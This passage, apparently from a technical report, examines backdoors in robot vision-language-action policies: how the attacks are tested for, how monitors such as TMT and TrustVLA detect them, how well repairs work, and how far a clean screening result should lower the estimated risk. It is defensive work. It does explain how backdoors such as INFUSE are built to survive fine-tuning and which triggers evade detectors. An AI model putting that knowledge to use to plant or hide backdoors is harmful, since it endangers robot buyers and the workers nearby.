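Testing objects as triggers takes longer. If the tester adds each of 1,000 simulated objects to the scene for three rollouts, and flags any object with which the robot fails all three times, the test takes about 42 hours. A clean policy that succeeds 95% of the time would fail three times in a row with probability 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, so the chance of at least one false alarm among the 1,000 objects is roughly one in eight. In practice it would be higher, because some objects get in the arm's way. The tester can identify those objects by repeating the flagged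 cases with a different policy, if one is available for the same arm.

This test would miss a weaker backdoor. If the payload occurs in only one in five triggered rollouts, the tester needs 14 rollouts per object for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Testing 1,000 objects would take about eight days, and the tester would still have to recognise that one odd rollout among 14 was more than an ordinary failure.

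Starting poses are easier to search in one respect, since a trigger meant to go unnoticed has to be close to the normal pose. The tester can sample small shifts around that pose and check only the policy's first action for each. At six actions a second, a million poses take a little under two days. The State Backdoor reversed the direction of every movement, so a tester could look for tiny changes of pose that reverse the first movement. Nobody appears to have tried this, and it would miss a payload that starts later in the task.

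Testing every combination of possible triggers takes too long. Pairing 1,000 objects with 1,000 words would require a million rollouts, even at one per pair, and take about 19 months on one graphics card. It is faster to change many things in the same rollout, for instance by putting ten unusual objects on the table, adding an unusual word and shifting the starting pose. If the robot misbehaves, the tester removes the changes one by one to find out which mattered. But clutter makes clean policies fail more often, and it can also interfere with the attack. Extra objects similar to GoBA's trigger made that attack less reliable.

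The software should record more than success or failure, whatever the tester varies. A log of which objects the gripper touched would reveal GoBA's payload, and a log of when the gripper opened would reveal DropVLA's. To detect a slow drift, the tester can compare the arm's paths in the same scene with and without the change.

### From repeated classification to internal monitors

Watching the arm can miss a payload that looks like ordinary work. Several research groups therefore built monitors that examine the network itself during a run and flag anything that looks unusual.

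*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) described an early run-time detector that doesn't inspect the network's internals. Gao, Xu and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect a victim to guess a secret trigger, which can have any shape, size or position, so they looked for a side effect of triggers that work on any picture. Suppose an attacker has trained a network that reads handwritten digits to answer "7" whenever a small square appears in the corner. If a defender blends a clean picture of an 8 with various other digits, the answer keeps changing, but if the 8 has the square on it, the answer usually stays at 7.

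STRIP measures this with entropy. It blends the incoming picture with N others, records the probability y_i that the network gives to each class i, and calculates

H = −(1/N) × Σ over the N blends of Σ y_i log₂ y_i

A low H means the network gives the same confident answer every time, which suggests a trigger. The defender sets the threshold for H using only clean images. Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on five combinations of trigger and dataset, with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each. At a 1% false alarm rate, STRIP missed no triggered images in four of the tests and 1.85% in the fifth.

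The networks used to test STRIP had between 80,000 and 310,000 weights and produced a single answer for each input. A backdoored robot policy need not repeat one fixed output. For example, the movement towards GoBA's object depends on where the arm and the object are. Gao and colleagues also say that STRIP appears ineffective against triggers that work only for certain kinds of picture.

### How TMT scores a run

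*TMT* describes a monitor with two branches, both of which learn what is normal from clean runs of the suspect policy. The defender needs access to the policy's internal values, but doesn't need the trigger, the original training data or a clean copy of the policy.

The first branch checks the input to the main network. Each time the robot asks for new actions, the policy turns the images and the instruction into N tokens, each of them a list of d numbers. Call the whole set X. During training, the defender mixes X with random noise ε in varying proportions,

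Z = (1 − t)X + tε

and trains a small network f to predict ε − X from the mixture. With t = 0 the mixture is just X, and since the noise averages out to zero, the best prediction is −X. The score is the remaining error:

s₁ = ‖X + f(X)‖² / (N × d)

For inputs like those in the clean runs, the network f has learned to get close to −X, and the score is low. For unfamiliar inputs, the error is larger. f also receives the average of the tokens from the previous request, which carries some information about what the robot was just doing. On familiar tasks, leaving out this average lowered the detection rate for GoBA from 95.4% to 89.8%.

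The second branch follows the tokens through the main network. If H_k stands for their values after layer k, the change made by the next layer is

Δ_k = (H_{k+1} − H_k) / σ_k

where σ_k is the usual size of the change at that layer. Another small network, g, learns to predict Δ_k from H_k in clean runs. The score s₂ is the average squared prediction error for the tokens with the largest errors. The idea is that a trigger may produce an input that looks fairly normal and yet make the network process it in an abnormal way.

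The defender uses further clean runs to set a threshold for each branch. For the first branch, the threshold is the 99th percentile of the runs' highest scores, plus a margin. The monitor raises an alarm if either score goes above its threshold at any point.

The second branch monitors only one pair of neighbouring layers, and choosing that pair requires a triggered run. The first branch has to flag a suspicious run on a familiar task, and the second branch has to confirm it from its own errors. The software then selects the pair where those errors stood out most. A firm that has never encountered the trigger therefore can't set up the second branch this way.

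### How TrustVLA scores a run

TrustVLA, the monitor built by Fu and colleagues, rests on a more specific idea of what a visual trigger does inside the policy. For each piece of the image and each layer, it uses the language model's output layer to calculate a score z_k for every token k in the vocabulary. It converts these into a measure of uncertainty:

S = Σ (exp(z_k) + 1)

u = V / (S + V)

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. In a normal scene, u varies across the image because a cup, a bare table and the gripper give the model different amounts of information. In policies with the BadVLA or INFUSE backdoor, a trigger made u nearly uniform. TrustVLA combines this uniformity with two other signs: a change in how evidence builds up through the layers and an unusual spread of u in the first layer. It flags the image if the total exceeds a threshold set on clean runs.

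TrustVLA then tries to find the trigger. It picks out pieces of the image that receive more attention in the late layers than in the network as a whole. It covers small groups of these, at most 16 of the image's 256 pieces at a time, and checks whether the total falls back to normal. If it does, TrustVLA fills the covered area with plausible background before the policy chooses its next action. If no group works, it goes into a fail-safe state. *When Attention Betrays* (2026) presents a related monitor, Bera, which also uses attention in the deeper layers to find trigger tokens.

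This design limits what TrustVLA can be expected to catch. Fu and colleagues claim good results for triggers confined to a small part of the image, and exclude triggers in words or the robot's joint readings. They also consider triggers that can't be separated from the task's objects difficult.

### The comparison on unfamiliar tasks

*TMT* reports the largest comparison of such monitors. It plants BadVLA, GoBA and DropVLA backdoors in OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA that outputs chunks of actions. Each monitor is trained on clean runs of three LIBERO-10 tasks and tested on the rest. This is hard because a new task also produces new images and movements, which a monitor can easily mistake for an attack.

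The comparison also included methods that look for ordinary failures or unfamiliar situations. Deep SVDD measures how far the policy's internal values are from the centre of the clean ones. ReDiffuser and FIPER use a network's error in predicting the output of a fixed random network. This error tends to grow when the input is unfamiliar. In each cell, the first figure is the share of triggered rollouts the detector flagged, and the second is the share of clean rollouts it wrongly flagged.

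| Detector | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | 100% / 0.57% | 83.4% / 8.57% | 73.6% / 0% |
| TrustVLA | 100% / 0.57% | 18.0% / 50.9% | 0.4% / 0.4% |
| STRIP | 22.6% / 0% | 4.0% / 0% | 0.8% / 2.0% |
| ReDiffuser | 100% / 4.0% | 15.1% / 0.29% | 22.8% / 0% |
| FIPER | 0% / 1.7% | 5.1% / 1.1% | 26.0% / 0% |
| Deep SVDD | 0% / 43.7% | 42.9% / 42.9% | 20.0% / 16.8% |

The rates are consistent with 350 rollouts of each kind for BadVLA and GoBA and 250 for DropVLA. TMT raised no false alarms for DropVLA, but if there were 250 rollouts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.2% by the rule of three.

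TMT clearly did best, but its second branch accounted for nearly all of its success on GoBA and DropVLA. The first branch alone detected 0.57% of the GoBA rollouts and 15.2% of the DropVLA ones. Those two figures are the better guide for a firm that hasn't yet caught a triggered run, because it would need one to choose the second branch's layers. On BadVLA, however, the first branch alone detected every triggered rollout.

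The manufacturer with the packing arm is in a better position than these results suggest, because it can record clean runs of the exact task the robot will do. With detectors trained on clean runs of all the tasks, TMT detected 100% of BadVLA, 95.4% of GoBA and 100% of DropVLA rollouts, with false alarms between 0.6% and 1.6%. The first branch alone achieved the same detection rates. Several other detectors also did much better. For example, STRIP's detection rate on GoBA rose from 4% to 80.4%. The advantage would shrink whenever the factory introduced a new kind of box or moved the camera.

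### Why TrustVLA's own results look so different

Fu and colleagues report that, in their own tests on OpenVLA, TrustVLA detected 1,989 of 2,000 triggered rollouts under the BadVLA attack and all 2,000 under INFUSE. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean rollouts for either attack. When the BadVLA trigger was in view, the unprotected policy never completed its task, but with TrustVLA filling in the suspicious area, it completed between 84.0% and 97.6% of rollouts, depending on the set of tasks.

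The two papers agree on BadVLA, the only attack they both tested, but disagree about how far the method extends to other attacks. GoBA's trigger is a box that the arm then picks up, so it is hardly separate from the task. The DropVLA backdoor in the comparison needed the word "carefully" as well as a red dot, and TrustVLA does not cover word triggers. Unfamiliar tasks don't seem to be the main cause of the low detection rates, because TrustVLA still detected only 18.6% of GoBA and 10.0% of DropVLA rollouts when it had clean runs from every task.

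A lack of clean data might explain some of the false alarms. When Fu and colleagues set the threshold from five clean samples in a smaller diagnostic test, 17.2% of clean samples set off the alarm, compared with 2.5% when they used 40. Even the 17.2% rate is far below the 50.9% in the GoBA comparison.

TrustVLA probably detects the kind of trigger it was made for well, but a firm can't know in advance whether an attacker has used that kind.

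### How far to trust the comparison

*TMT* calls its comparison post hoc, meaning that the researchers hadn't specified the analysis in advance. They also built the winning detector and adapted all its rivals to robot policies themselves. They had more reason to optimise their own method than to optimise a tool designed for image classifiers.

Some of the rival methods' poor results seem to come from how they were set up. On unfamiliar GoBA tasks, STRIP had a ROC-AUC of 0.94, so it ranked most triggered rollouts above most clean ones, but it flagged only 4% of the triggered rollouts because its threshold was in the wrong place. FIPER's ROC-AUC for BadVLA was 0.000, which means that triggered rollouts nearly always scored lower than clean ones. An alarm for unusually low scores could have separated the two almost perfectly. A defender wouldn't know in advance whether triggered rollouts would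 score high or low, but could set a threshold at both ends.

This makes the gap between TMT and the other methods less informative, but it doesn't make TMT's own detection rates wrong. An independent hidden test like TrojAI's would be more convincing. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* reports that attacks designed against such tests have evaded some of them.

### Tests on real arms

TMT was also tested on a WidowX AI arm running π0.5 (a successor to π0) with a GoBA backdoor. The robot was supposed to put a carrot in a pot, but it picked up a knife instead when an eggplant was on the table. TMT's detectors were trained on clean runs of two pick-and-place tasks and tested on two others, with 30 rollouts per task. TMT detected every triggered rollout and raised no false alarms.

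This is encouraging, but the test was small. If the monitors saw 60 clean rollouts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 5%. The test may also have been easy. RND, a much simpler detector, had the same perfect result, although here it used only the robot's state, such as its joint readings, and not the policy's internal values. On the unfamiliar GoBA tasks in simulation, RND had detected fewer than 1% of triggered rollouts. Reaching for a knife on this table apparently produced arm movements so different from the normal ones that the joint readings were enough.

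TrustVLA detected none of the triggered rollouts in this test. The researchers left out STRIP because it has to run the policy several times for each new image, which took longer than the robot could wait.

Fu and colleagues used a different arm and the BadVLA attack, with a purple wooden block as the trigger. They tested π0.5 on two tasks, putting strawberries in a bowl and stacking blocks. With the trigger present, it succeeded once in 30 attempts on each. Switching on TrustVLA raised this to 15 successes with the strawberries and 24 with stacking, compared with 17 and 28 when the trigger was absent. A clean policy succeeded with the strawberries 26 times out of 30, so the backdoor had worsened performance on that task even without the trigger. An acceptance test with a known standard might have caught that before anyone looked for a trigger.

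### Before deployment and in operation

A monitor can raise a useful alarm only when a trigger appears. Running TMT on 10,000 ordinary rollouts before deployment would reveal nothing about a trigger that none of them contained. To screen a policy, the manufacturer has to run the monitor during the directed tests, so that each object, word or pose tried gets a monitor score as well as a test result.

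The combination can save time. TMT and TrustVLA both flagged BadVLA as soon as the trigger appeared, so for a backdoor of that kind a tester could check each object with a single image instead of a full rollout, and a thousand objects would take a few minutes. However, the detectors might also flag harmless objects that are merely unfamiliar. In a small test of this, Fu and colleagues added a harmless white or grey patch to one task, and TrustVLA raised no alarm in 40 rollouts. A test with many real objects would be harder to pass.

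If the trigger is a common object that was on the bench while the manufacturer recorded the clean runs, the monitor will learn that the triggered state is normal. The manufacturer should therefore record these runs with as little in view as the task allows. It should also record them with the compressed policy that the robot will use, since compression can change the internal values that the monitor reads.

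The monitor is more useful in operation than in test runs, because the attacker has to show the trigger to use it. Whether the alarm comes in time depends on the payload. For the GoBA rollouts that TMT detected on unfamiliar tasks, the alarm came on average 0.28 requests for new actions after the trigger appeared, well before the arm could carry anything away. For DropVLA it took 5.68 requests, and that attack is designed to open the gripper almost at once, so the robot would probably have dropped the box already.

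False alarms would also interrupt the manufacturer's work. An arm that packs 2,000 boxes a day would stop about 11 times a day at a false-alarm rate of 0.57%, and about 170 times at 8.57%. Workers who see a robot stop that often for no reason may well begin to restart it without checking what was on the table.

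## Can a suspect policy be made safe by retraining or repair?

Nearly every buyer fine-tunes a downloaded policy on its own robot and tasks, and this sometimes removes a backdoor. But the buyer's demonstrations presumably don't contain the trigger, so fine-tuning doesn't train the policy to respond to the trigger differently. The backdoor disappears only if fine-tuning happens to overwrite the weights it depends on.

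### A backdoor built to survive fine-tuning

INFUSE, the attack in *Inject Once Survive Later*, assumes the attacker controls a policy before its release but not what buyers do with it afterward. The researchers fine-tuned a clean policy for several kinds of task and measured how much each part of the network changed. The image encoders and language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that read the joint angles and produce the actions. A backdoor confined to the parts that barely change is therefore likely to survive the buyer's fine-tuning.

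To test this, the researchers planted backdoors while training policies on 90 LIBERO tasks, with objects such as a blue mug as the triggers. They then fine-tuned OpenVLA and π0.5 on clean demonstrations of the four usual LIBERO sets. They fine-tuned SpatialVLA on BridgeData V2, which contains recordings of a real robot arm, and tested it in a different simulator. They also ran a backdoored OpenVLA-OFT on a Franka arm, which had to knock objects over, cover them with a towel and put them in a box.

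INFUSE's attack success rate stayed high after the clean fine-tuning, while the rates of older attacks dropped sharply. The table gives the results after fine-tuning. The attack success rates are averages calculated with BadVLA's formula.

| Policy and tasks | Clean success, unattacked | Clean success, INFUSE | Attack success, INFUSE | Attack success, BadVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, four LIBERO sets | 95–98% | 92–98% | 95.3% | 31.7% |
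| π0.5, four LIBERO sets | 92–99% | 89–92% | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA, four simulated tasks | 17–100% | 15–96% | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, three tasks on a Franka arm | 18–46% | 18–44% | 79.8% | 36.6% |

The OpenVLA result on LIBERO is the most convincing. After fine-tuning, the INFUSE policy completed about 95% of rollouts without the trigger and 3% with it. The 79.8% attack success rate on the real arm is weaker evidence, because even the unattacked policy completed only 29% of trials on average. On the box task, the trigger cut success from 18% to 2%. That is a clear effect, but few firms would deploy a policy that fails four out of five trials without the trigger.

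Attack success after fine-tuning OpenVLA depended heavily on the backdoor's location, averaging 42.2% when the backdoor was spread across the whole network and 10.8% when it was in the parts that change most. A buyer can't tell from its own clean demonstrations which case it has.

*Inject Once Survive Later* suggests that future screens could look for parts of a network that change unusually little during fine-tuning. But the paper's measurements show that those parts also change very little in clean policies, so this would probably be a weak sign of a backdoor.

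### Why BadVLA's own test looks so different

*BadVLA* reports that its backdoor survives fine-tuning. The researchers took policies backdoored on one LIBERO set and fine-tuned them on each of the other three. Before fine-tuning, the policies completed none of the new tasks. Afterwards, they completed 70% to 100% of rollouts without the trigger, and attack success ranged from 71.2% to 100%, averaging 93% over the twelve combinations.

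Even the lowest score doesn't indicate a weaker backdoor. In that case, the policy completed 70.0% of rollouts without the trigger, compared with 98.3% for the baseline. The formula gives exactly this score, 71.2% (70.0/98.3), if the policy never completed a triggered rollout. The other eleven scores are also consistent with no triggered successes.

The most likely reason for the disagreement with INFUSE's developers is that the two teams fine-tuned the policy differently. BadVLA's attack freezes the backdoored image-processing part while training the rest of the network. If the researchers also froze that part in the later test, fine-tuning couldn't have altered the backdoor, but *BadVLA* doesn't specify whether they did. INFUSE's developers had an interest in showing that a rival attack fails. Their explanation is also incomplete, because BadVLA's backdoor is in the image-processing part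 too, and their own measurements show that this part changes little during fine-tuning.

If a buyer freezes the image encoders during retraining to save memory, any backdoor in those encoders will remain unchanged.

Even in the less alarming result, fine-tuning weakened the backdoor but didn't remove it. In the INFUSE paper's test on the LIBERO Object tasks, the fine-tuned BadVLA policy completed 95.5% of rollouts without the trigger and 60.6% with it. A weakened backdoor can still cause injuries, and a tester is more likely to mistake its effects for ordinary failures. Fine-tuning on the manufacturer's 300 packing demonstrations may weaken a backdoor, but the manufacturer shouldn't count on it to remove one.

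### Pruning inactive neurons

Deliberate repairs try to do what ordinary fine-tuning does only by luck. One of the oldest, developed for image classifiers, assumes that a backdoor uses neurons that the normal task leaves idle:

1. Run the policy on clean inputs and record each neuron's average activation.
2. Remove the least active neurons, a few at a time, until performance on the normal task begins to fall.
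3. Fine-tune what is left on clean data, to recover the lost performance and disturb any remains of the backdoor.

The defender needs clean data and the weights, but not the trigger. Success depends on the backdoor using neurons that are dormant on clean inputs. The dormant-neuron edits that Zeng and colleagues studied meet this condition. GoBA probably doesn't, because the arm reaches for the attacker's object with the same skills it uses for any other object. If the attacker has built the backdoor to survive fine-tuning, as INFUSE does, the final fine-tuning step may add little.

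There appears to be no published test of this procedure on a VLA. The nearest figures come from TrojAI, which extended its work to backdoor removal in 2022. Reese and colleagues report that after a simple form of weight pruning, backdoored traffic-sign classifiers still gave the attacker's answer on 24% of triggered images. Accuracy on clean images after pruning was 71% for the backdoored models and only 51% for models that had never had a backdoor. Fine-tuning might recover some of the lost accuracy, but a firm that prunes a clean policy because of a false alarm could ruin it.

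A more elaborate method did much better on the same task. One TrojAI team trained a second network to compare a classifier's internal activations with those for 300 clean reference images and substitute corrected values. Only 7% of triggered images then produced the attacker's answer, and accuracy on clean images was 96% for backdoored models and 98% for clean ones. However, the team had 288 classifiers to learn from, half of them backdoored, along with examples of triggered images, and nobody has a comparable collection of VLAs.

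Resetting suspicious weights has also worked poorly. In tests by INFUSE's developers, a defence that resets up to 20% of a policy's modules reduced the attack's success rate only from 95.3% to 90.4%. Resetting weights didn't remove the backdoors in Khilar's small language models either.

### Cleaning the image instead of the policy

A defender can leave the weights alone and try to remove the trigger from the camera image, but crude changes to the image don't remove it. When researchers compressed the images to 20% quality, INFUSE attacks still succeeded 87.5% of the time and BadVLA attacks 97.7% of the time.

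Bera, the method in *When Attention Betrays*, targets the trigger more precisely. It relies on the observation that clean and triggered images produce similar attention patterns in the early layers of the image encoder, while in the deeper layers attention shifts to the trigger. For each camera image, Bera does the following:

1. It compares every piece of the image with pieces from clean, successful runs. If b is the list of values the encoder produces for a piece, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of these values in the clean runs, the score is (b − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (b − μ). A high score means that the piece is unusual.
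2. It finds the pieces that receive the most attention in the deeper layers.
3. It masks the pieces that both steps pick out, and a separate network fills the gaps using the rest of the picture.
4. The policy chooses its action from the rebuilt image.

The defender needs clean runs of the robot's actual task and access to the encoder's internal values, but doesn't need to know the trigger or retrain the policy. The network that fills the gaps does need training on local images.

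The researchers tested Bera on real robots running OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA, a policy for robots with fingered hands. The tasks were grasping a drinks can, lifting a cube, pulling out a tissue and shaking hands. The trigger was a checkerboard covering a tenth of the view, and the payload was a dangerous movement such as hitting the table. The attack worked in 90% to 97% of trials without a defence and in 3% to 13% with Bera, or one to four trials out of 30. Task success without the trigger fell by at most one trial in 30.

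Even when the attack failed, the robot didn't always do its task correctly. With the trigger in view, DexGraspVLA performed the correct action in 74% of trials on average and the attacker's in about 8%, so in roughly one trial in six it did neither. The harm from these failures depends on the task, and a robot that loses its grip on a heavy box may be as dangerous as one under attack.

A large checkerboard is also an easy trigger to remove. Bera did less well against a red bottle cap, which blended into the scene better. It can't remove a trigger word or an unusual starting pose. Because Bera paints over unfamiliar things that attract attention, it could in principle erase a worker's hand from the image. A firm would need to test for this separately and keep any system that detects people independent of the rebuilt image.

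Bera leaves the backdoor in the weights, so the attack works again if a software update disables Bera or a colleague copies the checkpoint to a robot that doesn't run it.

### Retraining against a known trigger

*TMT* describes a repair that does change the weights. The method, self-distillation, uses the backdoored policy as its own teacher, on the assumption that its actions are correct when no trigger is present:

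1. Make two copies of the policy. Freeze one as the teacher and train the other, the student.
2. Set up two copies of the same simulated scene, one with the trigger and one without.
3. Let the teacher choose actions from the clean scene, and carry out the same actions in both scenes so that they stay in step.
4. Train the student to produce the teacher's clean action in both cases.

If o is the clean observation, õ the triggered one and u the instruction, training minimises the average of

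‖student(o, u) − teacher(o, u)‖² + ‖student(õ, u) − teacher(o, u)‖²

The first term preserves normal behaviour, and the second trains the student to ignore the trigger. The defender doesn't need a clean copy of the policy, which helps a firm that has only the copy it downloaded.

The researchers tried this on the ten LIBERO-10 tasks. The table gives the share of rollouts in which the robot completed the user's task, before and after the repair.

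| Backdoor | Without trigger, before | Without trigger, after | With trigger, before | With trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 94.0% | 91.8% | 0% | 92.2% |
| GoBA | 95.0% | 94.6% | 0.4% | 94.8% |
| DropVLA | 94.0% | 94.4% | 0% | 95.5% |

These are the best repair results for a VLA so far, but the method requires a defender who can reproduce the trigger, because the student was trained on pairs of observations with and without it. TMT's detector doesn't have this requirement. *TMT* calls the repair results preliminary, and they come only from simulation.

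A firm that has caught an attack in progress may well be able to meet this condition. If its monitor raised an alarm when an eggplant was on the table, the firm can put an eggplant in the simulator and check whether the behaviour returns. It should train on many sizes, positions and colours of eggplant, because GoBA's backdoors responded to some versions of an object and not to others. If the firm uses the wrong version, the student may learn to ignore something that was never the trigger.

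The student also copies whatever the teacher does in the supposedly clean scenes. If the teacher has another backdoor, triggered by an ordinary mug that happens to be on the table, the student will learn that behaviour as well.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger could try to reconstruct one and train against it, but the available evidence isn't encouraging. The Bera experiments included BTI-DBF(P), a method from image classification that does this by fine-tuning the model. On average, it reduced the share of triggered trials in which the dangerous movement occurred from 93% to 62% for OpenVLA and from 93% to 53% for DexGraspVLA. The researchers were comparing it with their own method and may not have tuned it as carefully.

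### Removal remains unsolved

Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows how to remove a backdoor completely without harming a model's normal performance. The repairs in TrojAI could reduce the threat, but defenders couldn't be certain that a repaired model was clean.

The robot results don't change this conclusion. In each experiment, the researchers planted a backdoor and measured whether that one still worked, but a firm with a suspect policy doesn't know how many backdoors it contains. The mathematical defences that neutralise a backdoor without finding it aren't known to work for robot arms.

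### Reject, retrain or repair

A firm with a suspect policy must therefore choose between replacing it and accepting some doubt. The costs below are for a policy like OpenVLA.

| Choice | Main cost | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the checkpoint and use another policy | 10–15 GPU-hours to fine-tune the replacement with an adapter, then new acceptance tests and screening | A confirmed trigger, an unexplained change to the files, or a serious doubt that further tests can't settle |
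| Repeat the fine-tuning from the same download | 10–15 GPU-hours, plus a check of the demonstrations | The behaviour appears in the fine-tuned policy but not in the download |
| Train a new policy from the original language model and image encoders | About 21,500 GPU-hours, plus data preparation and engineers' time | Strong evidence against the download, good reason to trust the original models, and no suitable replacement |
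| Repair the policy and screen it again | Building triggered scenes, another training run, and all the screening again | A known trigger that the firm can reproduce, no suitable replacement, and good results on versions of the trigger left out of the repair |

Rejecting the policy will usually be the manufacturer's best choice. It had to fine-tune the policy anyway, and fine-tuning a different download takes less than a day of computing. The bigger drawbacks are having to repeat the tests and perhaps ending up with a policy that packs boxes less well. The replacement should not be a fine-tuned version of the rejected checkpoint, because any backdoor may have survived the fine-tuning.

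Repeating the fine-tuning makes sense if a contractor did it the first time and the manufacturer trusts the pretrained policy it downloaded. But if the backdoor came from a bad demonstration, training on the same 300 recordings could plant it again, so the manufacturer has to find the bad recordings first or make new ones.

Training from the original models is far more expensive. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, computing alone would cost about $43,000, not counting failed runs. An industry group could share that cost among its members, but the doubts about the robot data and the original models would remain.

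Repair is easiest to justify when the firm knows the trigger and has no good alternative, for instance because only one available policy can control its robot. Knowing the trigger lets the firm measure how well the repair worked. If the payload never occurs in 300 triggered rollouts, its rate for that version of the trigger is below about 1% by the rule of three. Those rollouts would take a little over four hours on one graphics card. The firm should count how often the payload occurs as well as how often the task fails.

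A firm that repairs a suspect policy should screen it again with methods that played no part in the repair. If the firm reconstructs a trigger, trains the policy to ignore it and repeats the same search, it may find nothing even though the real trigger still works. The firm also needs new clean runs for any monitor that reads the policy's internal values, because the repair has changed those values.

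## How far should a clean screening result lower the estimated risk?

A clean screening result lowers the probability that a policy contains a backdoor, but often by less than people expect. The reduction depends on how likely a backdoor was beforehand (the prior), how often the screen catches one, and how often it flags a clean policy. Bayes' rule combines these. If π is the prior, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the probability of a backdoor after a clean result is

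π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

and after a flag it is

πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

In a hypothetical example, 1 in 1,000 policies has a backdoor, and a screen detects 80% of backdoored policies and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Among 100,000 policies, 100 would have a backdoor, and the screen would flag 80 of them and miss 20. It would also flag 4,995 of the 99,900 clean policies and pass the other 94,905. A clean result would therefore lower the estimated risk from 1 in 1,000 to 20 in 94,925, or about 1 in 4,700. A flag would raise it only to 80 in 5,075, or about 1.6%.

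With a detection rate of 20%, the screen would miss 80 of the 100. A clean result would leave the probability at about 1 in 1,190, close to its value before screening.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works through the same problem for software that detects network intrusions. Its example is a small site that logs a million events a day, about 20 of them from real attacks. Even if the software caught every attack, only about two-thirds of its alarms would be real at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, and about 2% at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

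Axelsson also noticed that because attacks are so rare, the absence of an alarm looks reassuring even when the detector is bad. The same is true when screening policies for backdoors. In the invented example, a policy that passes is 99.98% likely to be clean, but it was already 99.9% likely to be clean before screening.

False-alarm rates that seem tolerable in a paper can make a flag nearly worthless. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), which focuses mainly on limiting the damage from unnecessary repairs, describes a screen for classifiers as conservative because it passed three-quarters of clean models. Even if such a screen caught every backdoor, a flag would raise the estimated probability of a backdoor from 0.1% to only about 0.4%.

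### Nobody has measured the base rate

The prior should ideally come from a base rate, the share of comparable policies that have a backdoor. Nobody appears to have published one for robot policies, or for backdoors in the weights of public models generally. TrojAI's test sets can't provide one, because the organisers chose to backdoor about half the models. With a prior of 50%, a flag from the invented 80% screen would mean a 94% probability of a backdoor. A screen can therefore look far more convincing in such a test than it would on real downloads.

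The available counts for public models concern malicious code, and they vary enormously. *Models Are Codes* (2024) reports 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 on Hugging Face, or about 1 in 7,700. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) gives a count of about 1 in 27 repositories, but this includes models with harmless code. A Russian news report, *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), says a security specialist named Düzgün searched 3.27 million repositories and found five malicious ones. In the campaign Düzgün studied most closely, the attackers attached a Windows program to the model file and altered the chat template, but did not change the weights.

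None of these rates can replace the missing one, because they don't cover backdoors in the weights. For instance, *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) counts a model as malicious if it does something dangerous on the computer, such as opening a network connection or running a command.

Someone could measure the base rate of backdoors by screening publicly available robot policies, but it would take thousands of them. If a survey of N unrelated policies found no backdoors, the rule of three would put the true rate below about 3/(N × d), where d is the detection rate. To get below 1 in 1,000 with an 80% detection rate, the survey would need 3,750 policies, and someone would have to investigate about 190 false alarms. With a 20% detection rate, it would need 15,000 policies. The survey would also give only an average rate. The prior should be higher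 for a policy from a stranger's account than for one that a known laboratory has signed, and it may need to be higher for a firm that attackers have reason to target.

### Detection rates depend on what the attacker does

A detection rate applies only to the attacks tested. An attacker who knows the screen can choose a different attack, or adjust one until it passes. Khilar tried three successive rules for deciding which weights to examine and defeated each with an attack that took few resources.

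Rates can also change a lot without any such effort. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) compares several screens for networks that locate and label objects in pictures. One of them, MIA, had a ROC-AUC of 0.91 for one attack, which fell to 0.40 when the researchers changed only the set of pictures. For another attack it was 0.00. The paper presents a rival screen, so its developers had some interest in MIA doing badly, but a buyer who saw only the 0.91 would have greatly overestimated MIA's performance in the other tests.

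There is a theoretical reason to expect this. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) treats the poisoned training data as a mixture of two distributions:

P₁ = γP_b + (1 − γ)P₀

Clean training examples come from a distribution P₀, altered ones come from P_b, and γ is the fraction altered. If the two distributions are identical, the poisoning is undetectable but also harmless, because the altered data would plant no backdoor. Detection gets harder as the distributions get closer. Khilar cites a result in which the detectability of a backdoor from the weights depends on γ × N × TV, where N is the number of training examples and TV measures how far apart the distributions are. The product γN is the expected number of altered examples. A detection rate measured on heavily poisoned models, like those used to test Microsoft's scanner, is therefore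 weak evidence of how often a scanner would detect a DropVLA backdoor planted with one or two bad demonstrations.

### Using ranges and worst cases

A firm can still do the calculation with a range of plausible figures and see which conclusions hold across that range. The table uses a 5% false-alarm rate throughout, and all its inputs are invented.

| Prior | After a clean result, 80% detection | After a clean result, 20% detection | After a clean result, 5% detection | After a flag, 80% detection |
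|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 470 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 100 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4,700 | 1 in 1,190 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 47,500 | 1 in 11,900 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% |

The prior matters more here than the screening result. With 80% detection, a clean result lowers the probability by a factor of less than five, while the priors differ by a factor of 100. When the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate, as in the 5% column, a clean result does not change the probability.

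The estimate should use the lowest detection rate among the attacks the firm is worried about, not the average. Suppose a screen catches 95% of backdoors triggered by image patches, 80% of those triggered by words, 60% of those triggered by objects and 5% of those triggered by unusual starting poses. The average is 60%, but an attacker who has read the same figures will use a starting pose. An average makes sense for accidental faults because nobody chooses them to evade the screen.

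For attack types that nobody has tested, the detection rate is unknown, and the firm shouldn't assume it matches the rate for tested types. The cautious choice is to leave the estimated risk from untested types unchanged after a clean result. Suppose 30 of the 100 backdoored policies in the original example use untested types, which the screen flags no more often than it flags clean policies. About 28 or 29 of these would pass, along with 14 of the other 70. The estimated risk after a clean result would then be about 1 in 2,200 instead of 1 in 4,700. Even if the screen caught every backdoor of a tested type, the risk would fall only to about 1 in 3,300, so beyond a certain point, covering a new kind of trigger is more useful than improving detection of an old one.

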